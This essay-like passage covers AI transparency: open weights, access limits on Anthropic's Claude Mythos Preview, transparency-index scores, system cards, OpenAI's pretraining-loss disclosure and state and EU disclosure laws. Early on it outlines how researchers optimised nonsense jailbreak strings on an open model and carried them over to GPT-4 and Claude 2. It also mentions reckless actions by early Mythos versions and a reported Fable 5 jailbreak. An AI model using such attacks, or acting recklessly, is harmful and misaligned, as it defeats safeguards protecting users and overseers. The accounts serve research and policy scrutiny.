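Someone who downloads a model's weights has a file that the developer can't change or withdraw, so other researchers can run the same test on the same file years later. They can also check that their copies are identical, which is much easier than proving that a program came from particular source code.

Open weights also let researchers study a model separately from the product built around it. DeepSeek's app cut off answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. When reporters and researchers ran R1 outside the app, without its filters, it still gave slanted answers on some of these subjects, so part of the censorship was in the model itself. The American company Perplexity then retrained R1 to remove the slant and published the result. Neither the test nor the retraining would have been possible if R1 had been available only through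 DeepSeek's app.

Researchers can even use open weights to find flaws in closed models. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a way to find strings of apparent nonsense that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They worked mainly with Vicuna, a chatbot that other academics had built from Meta's LLaMA. Because they had the weights, they could calculate which changes to a string were most likely to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. They tried the most promising changes, kept the best and repeated this many times.

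The researchers then tried the strings on closed models. Their best attacks succeeded in about half of attempts on GPT-4 but only about 2 per cent on Claude 2. Calculating the strings had required an open model's weights, which customers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 do not have. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the companies could block those strings, but anyone with an open model, including attackers, could produce new ones.

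Open weights alone leave a lot hidden. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper but did not publish the training data or all the code, and Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the missing parts. Without the data, researchers can't be sure whether a model solved a test question or had seen the answer in training. A few non-profits, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish data and code as well as weights, but their models are less capable than the leading closed ones.

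Open models are also harder to repair, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. OpenAI or Anthropic can correct a closed model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable's hidden limit.

Researchers still rely heavily on closed models. In the biomedical papers that Wolfrath and colleagues counted, 78 per cent of uses involved commercial closed models and 12 per cent involved open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found a higher open-weight share elsewhere: 44 per cent of the 2026 research papers that used a single family of models used open weights.

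Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for the recent growth, while use of Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models declined from 2025 to 2026. After Dunivin adjusted for other differences, Chinese open models appeared in 37 per cent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions and 9 per cent of other papers. Many researchers outside China, then, have not adopted these models. Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that one reason is that researchers prefer to test products with millions of users, because flaws in those products pose the most immediate danger.

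### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

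Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

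Those flaws were in the software the partners were checking, so the programme produced a great deal of scrutiny of other organisations' code rather than of Anthropic's model. Partners could learn how well Mythos Preview found flaws and how often it raised false alarms. The terms gave them no right to investigate, for example, whether the model deceived its users, and they could not examine its weights because they used it through cloud services. Several also had reasons not to embarrass Anthropic, since Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in the company.

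Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of control. It also published a system card of more than 240 pages, which describes reckless actions by early versions of the model. Independent academics could read the card but had no general way to check its claims. In June, Anthropic listed "safety testers" among the groups it planned to give access to later.

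The case for limiting access was strong. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs and get users to install them. If both sides had received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could have done a lot of damage before the repairs arrived. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time to prepare. Its own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and it lost sales by withholding it. That makes its stated motive more believable, although describing the model as too dangerous to sell also brought the company good publicity.

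This argument supports keeping the model's hacking skills from strangers, but it doesn't fully explain why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. For example, Anthropic could have let approved academics study the model's honesty through an interface that blocked hacking requests, but the blocking might have failed. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to release such a model to everyone.

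A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same hacking abilities as Mythos but with filters over them, and said it was now confident in that protection. The filters were so sensitive that when a journalist asked "What is protein?", they switched the conversation to a weaker model. The reported jailbreak and the government's suspension of access followed within days. If the jailbreak report was right, it supports Anthropic's caution in April more than its confidence in June.

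By November the public could use Claude Fable 5.2, but only approved security teams and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model, so outsiders can now study much of the model's behaviour through Fable. They can't check everything Anthropic reports, because Fable's safeguards would interfere with some tests, such as a hacking test on which Mythos scored 76.3 per cent. Researchers approved for Mythos have less privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

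## What AI developers publish and what the law requires

Most people who want to know how Mythos behaves can't test it, so they depend on what Anthropic writes about it. The same is true to some degree of every leading model. Developers began publishing these accounts voluntarily, largely to reassure customers and governments, and some laws now require them.

### How the transparency index works

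The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, measures how much developers publish. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, and award a point for each satisfactory disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 34 questions on the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. One question is whether the company has disclosed how much computing power it used in the final training run.

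Two researchers score each answer separately, then discuss any disagreement. Companies see their provisional scores and can correct them or publish more. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into responding.

In October 2023, researchers scored ten developers on transparency by searching public documents, and the mean score was 37. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they asked 14 developers to answer the same questions in their own reports, and the mean rose to 58. Much of the improvement came from facts that companies first published in those reports.

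In 2025 the mean score fell to 40.69. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. The researchers titled their announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), but the 2025 mean is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

### How much of the fall was real

The 2025 edition covered a different group of companies. The developer with the top score in 2024, 85, was no longer included. Four companies were new, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14. Six companies appeared in all three editions:

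| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The mean for these six companies fell by 11 points, compared with 17 for the whole index. The change in which companies were included therefore explains roughly a third of the index's fall.

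The researchers also changed the questions, keeping nine as they were, reworking 36 and adding 55. They deliberately made some harder. For example, a developer could once earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

All six companies faced the same harder questions, though, and Amazon lost two points while Meta lost 29. Meta's fall probably reflects a real change, because the company published a long technical paper with Llama 2, the model behind its 2024 score, and nothing comparable with Llama 4. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers had to look for the information themselves. Anthropic also stopped submitting a report and lost only five points, so the missing report probably doesn't explain all of Mistral's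 loss.

The best evidence of a decline is independent of the totals. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, half as many as the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

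The six companies' mean was still seven points higher in 2025 than in 2023, but AI21 Labs and Amazon account for the entire gain. The mean for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell from 44.5 to 38 over the same period. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, and the researchers do not seem to have published one in 2026.

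### What a high score tells outsiders

The researchers award points for disclosure, and a company can earn many of them without giving anyone a way to check its statements. It can even earn a point for a fact it doesn't disclose. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider and doesn't know how much energy they used gets the point for energy use by saying so and naming the provider. This is fair to the developer, but readers still don't learn how much energy was used.

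Some of the questions bear on verification, such as whether the developer has released the model's weights, given a third party access to the training data, or published the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests. A company that had done all of these would be much easier to scrutinise. But each counts for one point in the total score, the same as a question about the company's organisation chart or its plans for future products.

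As a result, a company's score can be a poor guide to how far outsiders can examine its model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although anyone could download the models they were scored on. Writer, whose customers could use its model only through an interface, was among the three highest scorers. Writer disclosed more about how it had built its model, but researchers could run far more tests on DeepSeek's.

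Market pressure may also explain some of the differences in scores. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM and Writer, were consistently more open than the rest. Their customers may ask more questions before they buy, although these companies may also have fewer secrets that rivals want. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

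Most companies disclosed the least about training data and computing power, and more about matters such as their rules for users. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for the resources behind their models. This pattern looks rather like the selective disclosure in company environmental reports, but the index at least lists what is missing.

### Which claims in a system card outsiders can check

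A system card gives more detail than an index score, but outsiders can check some of its claims more easily than others. If a developer reports a result on a public test, a customer can run the same test on the released model, but may get a different result because the developer used other prompts, more computing time or extra tools. Researchers need the developer's code and prompts to tell an honest difference in method from an inflated score. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests.

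Even a result that others can reproduce may be misleading if the model saw the questions during training. Suppose a model solves half of the problems that are new to it and all of those whose answers it has already seen. If it has seen the answers to 30 per cent of a test, it will score 65 per cent. Every customer who repeats the test will get about the same score, but only someone who knows the training data can tell that it is 15 points too high. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed this overlap.

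Customers can't check claims based on a version of the model without safeguards, its hidden reasoning, or its behaviour inside the company. Invited evaluators can check some of these claims if the developer gives them the necessary access. For the rest, readers have to decide whether the developer had a reason to mislead them. An embarrassing admission, such as Anthropic's account of reckless behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview, is more believable than a reassuring result, though a company can admit small faults to make its other claims more convincing.

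A system card can lead to scrutiny even when its claims are impossible to test. Critics of Claude Fable 5's hidden limit didn't need to verify that it existed, because Anthropic had no reason to invent it.

### Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its name for this kind of document, although it had promised governments it would report on the abilities and risks of important new models. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. It published a card about three weeks later, but critics complained that the card contained little about tests for dangerous abilities.

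That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The commitment was voluntary, so no regulator could punish the delay. For those three weeks, people were using one of the most capable models in the world without Google's account of its risks. Google may well have done the tests properly, but outsiders could not examine the results.

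When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it published a short model card with the weights, but no full technical paper. It also advertised a high position on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Meta had earned this position with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which users could not download. Meta had mentioned that the version was experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

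LMArena ranked the version of Meta's model that people could download 32nd, while the version behind the advertised score had ranked second. The advertised score had failed the match test, much as Volkswagen's test results did, and outsiders could establish this because Meta had released the weights. LMArena changed its rules afterwards. Outsiders would have found it harder to show that a developer had tested one version and sold another if the model ran only on the developer's servers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Google's.

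### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers almost never reveal this information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. By then, several people in the industry were calling for developers to slow down, so the pressure came more from a public debate about safety than from customers.

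The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. Researchers give the model a text and look up the probability it assigned to each word or part of a word, given the text before it. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, so better predictions give a lower loss. If a model gave the correct word a probability of 50 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04.

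OpenAI reported the loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own software code. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plotted the loss against each model's release date and fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Before that point loss fell by 0.022 per year, and after it by 0.156 per year, about seven times as fast. These rates are equivalent to perplexity falling by about 2 per cent and 14 per cent per year.

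Outsiders could not have made this calculation from customers' experience of the models, because later training also improves the products. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from sources other than pretraining, which began to improve quickly only in 2026.

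To get its figure of seven, METR assumed that progress was steady on both sides of a single break, although few models came after the break. It left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation and used release dates. If OpenAI finished training a model long before releasing it, the real acceleration may have begun earlier or been more gradual.

METR also had to accept OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI admitted that the test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's way of measuring might have produced the shape of the curve. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model to predict. If a passage has a total loss of 100, its average loss is 2 when the tokenizer cuts it into 50 pieces and 2.5 when it cuts it into 40 longer pieces, even though the model predicts the passage equally well.

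OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new one split code into fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart would understate the progress made before 2026. The recent fall would still be real, but less than seven times as fast as the earlier one.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show why loss fell faster or whether the new pace will last. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the jump is mostly a delayed catch-up. The data can't confirm or rule this out because OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power each model had used, which Raschka also wanted to see.

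On 4 December, Anthropic responded to its rival's disclosure by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) described this as "responding in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outside critics alone probably could not have achieved this. However, each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

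Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements, because the test text comes from its private code. That matters more for a rule that restricts companies than for a chart that informs a debate, and Pachocki wanted to use loss for such a rule. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan objected, among other things, that loss doesn't capture what models learn later in training, when they practise tasks such as writing code.

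A company could also manipulate its model's measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite and it would appear very weak under a limit based on loss. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones might work. Larsen and colleagues conclude that, unless everyone trusts the companies, auditors would have to inspect the training methods and data. They still support a limit, and think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test text.

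### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss curves. American states and the European Union require other disclosures, and some of their rules also provide for outside evaluation.

| Rule | What developers must publish | Outside evaluation | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | No duty, but the report must say how far outsiders took part | No duty |
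| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | No duty | No duty |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | A yearly audit of whether the developer followed the required procedures | Auditors get the materials they reasonably need |
| EU code of practice, backed by enforcement since August 2026 | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Yes, unless a new model is about as safe as an earlier one | "Adequate" access, with at least 20 working days recommended |

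California's law applies most fully to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, and can be fined for not following it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the report on each new model must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its report on the model. A developer that did the same with a model covered by the law would now be breaking the law.

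A developer can still comply by reporting that no outsider took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement. Another California Legislature analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to California's emergency office, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports could help with events like the break-in at Hugging Face, which mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the office depends on what the developer knows and chooses to recognise as a risk.

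*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law makes whistleblowing easier by protecting employees who report serious dangers. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

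The computing power threshold may also leave out important models. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that count includes all the training the law considers, California did not require a report on those models, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, because computing power is one of the facts developers most often withhold.

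New York's law will be similar but will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law goes further by requiring audits. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. They will check whether the developer followed its own framework and published what it should, not whether its models are safe. The audit of Ali Enterprises also focused on policies and documents, and it missed the lack of fire exits. The developer will also hire the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat before the reform.

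### The European code and the federal proposals

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the act. The duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the act should cover more of the models that Kaplan described.

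Of these rules, only the code covers in detail what evaluators need to see. Depending on the risk, their access may include the model's reasoning, some of its inner workings and a version with few safeguards. The code recommends giving them 20 working days, far more than Apollo and AISI each had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code, developers should bring in independent evaluators for each new model and at least every six months for their most capable ones. The main exception covers a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer presumably makes that comparison before any outsider has tested the new model.

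A developer must send the EU's AI Office a full safety report before putting a model on the market, but has to publish only a summary, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. In California, anyone can read the developer's framework and reports, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules, notes that developers often redact the safety plans they publish. An independent researcher in Europe may therefore learn less, despite the stricter rules, unless the AI Office acts on the reports or makes them public.

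The US Congress could replace parts of the state laws. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft gave outside evaluators a role but did not require them to be licensed. Without some check on evaluators' competence, developers could look for an evaluator that was easy to satisfy.

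Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would struggle to persuade a court without good evidence from people who had tested the model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

International promises are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that decides for itself when testing is appropriate could keep this promise without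 inviting an outside evaluator. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.
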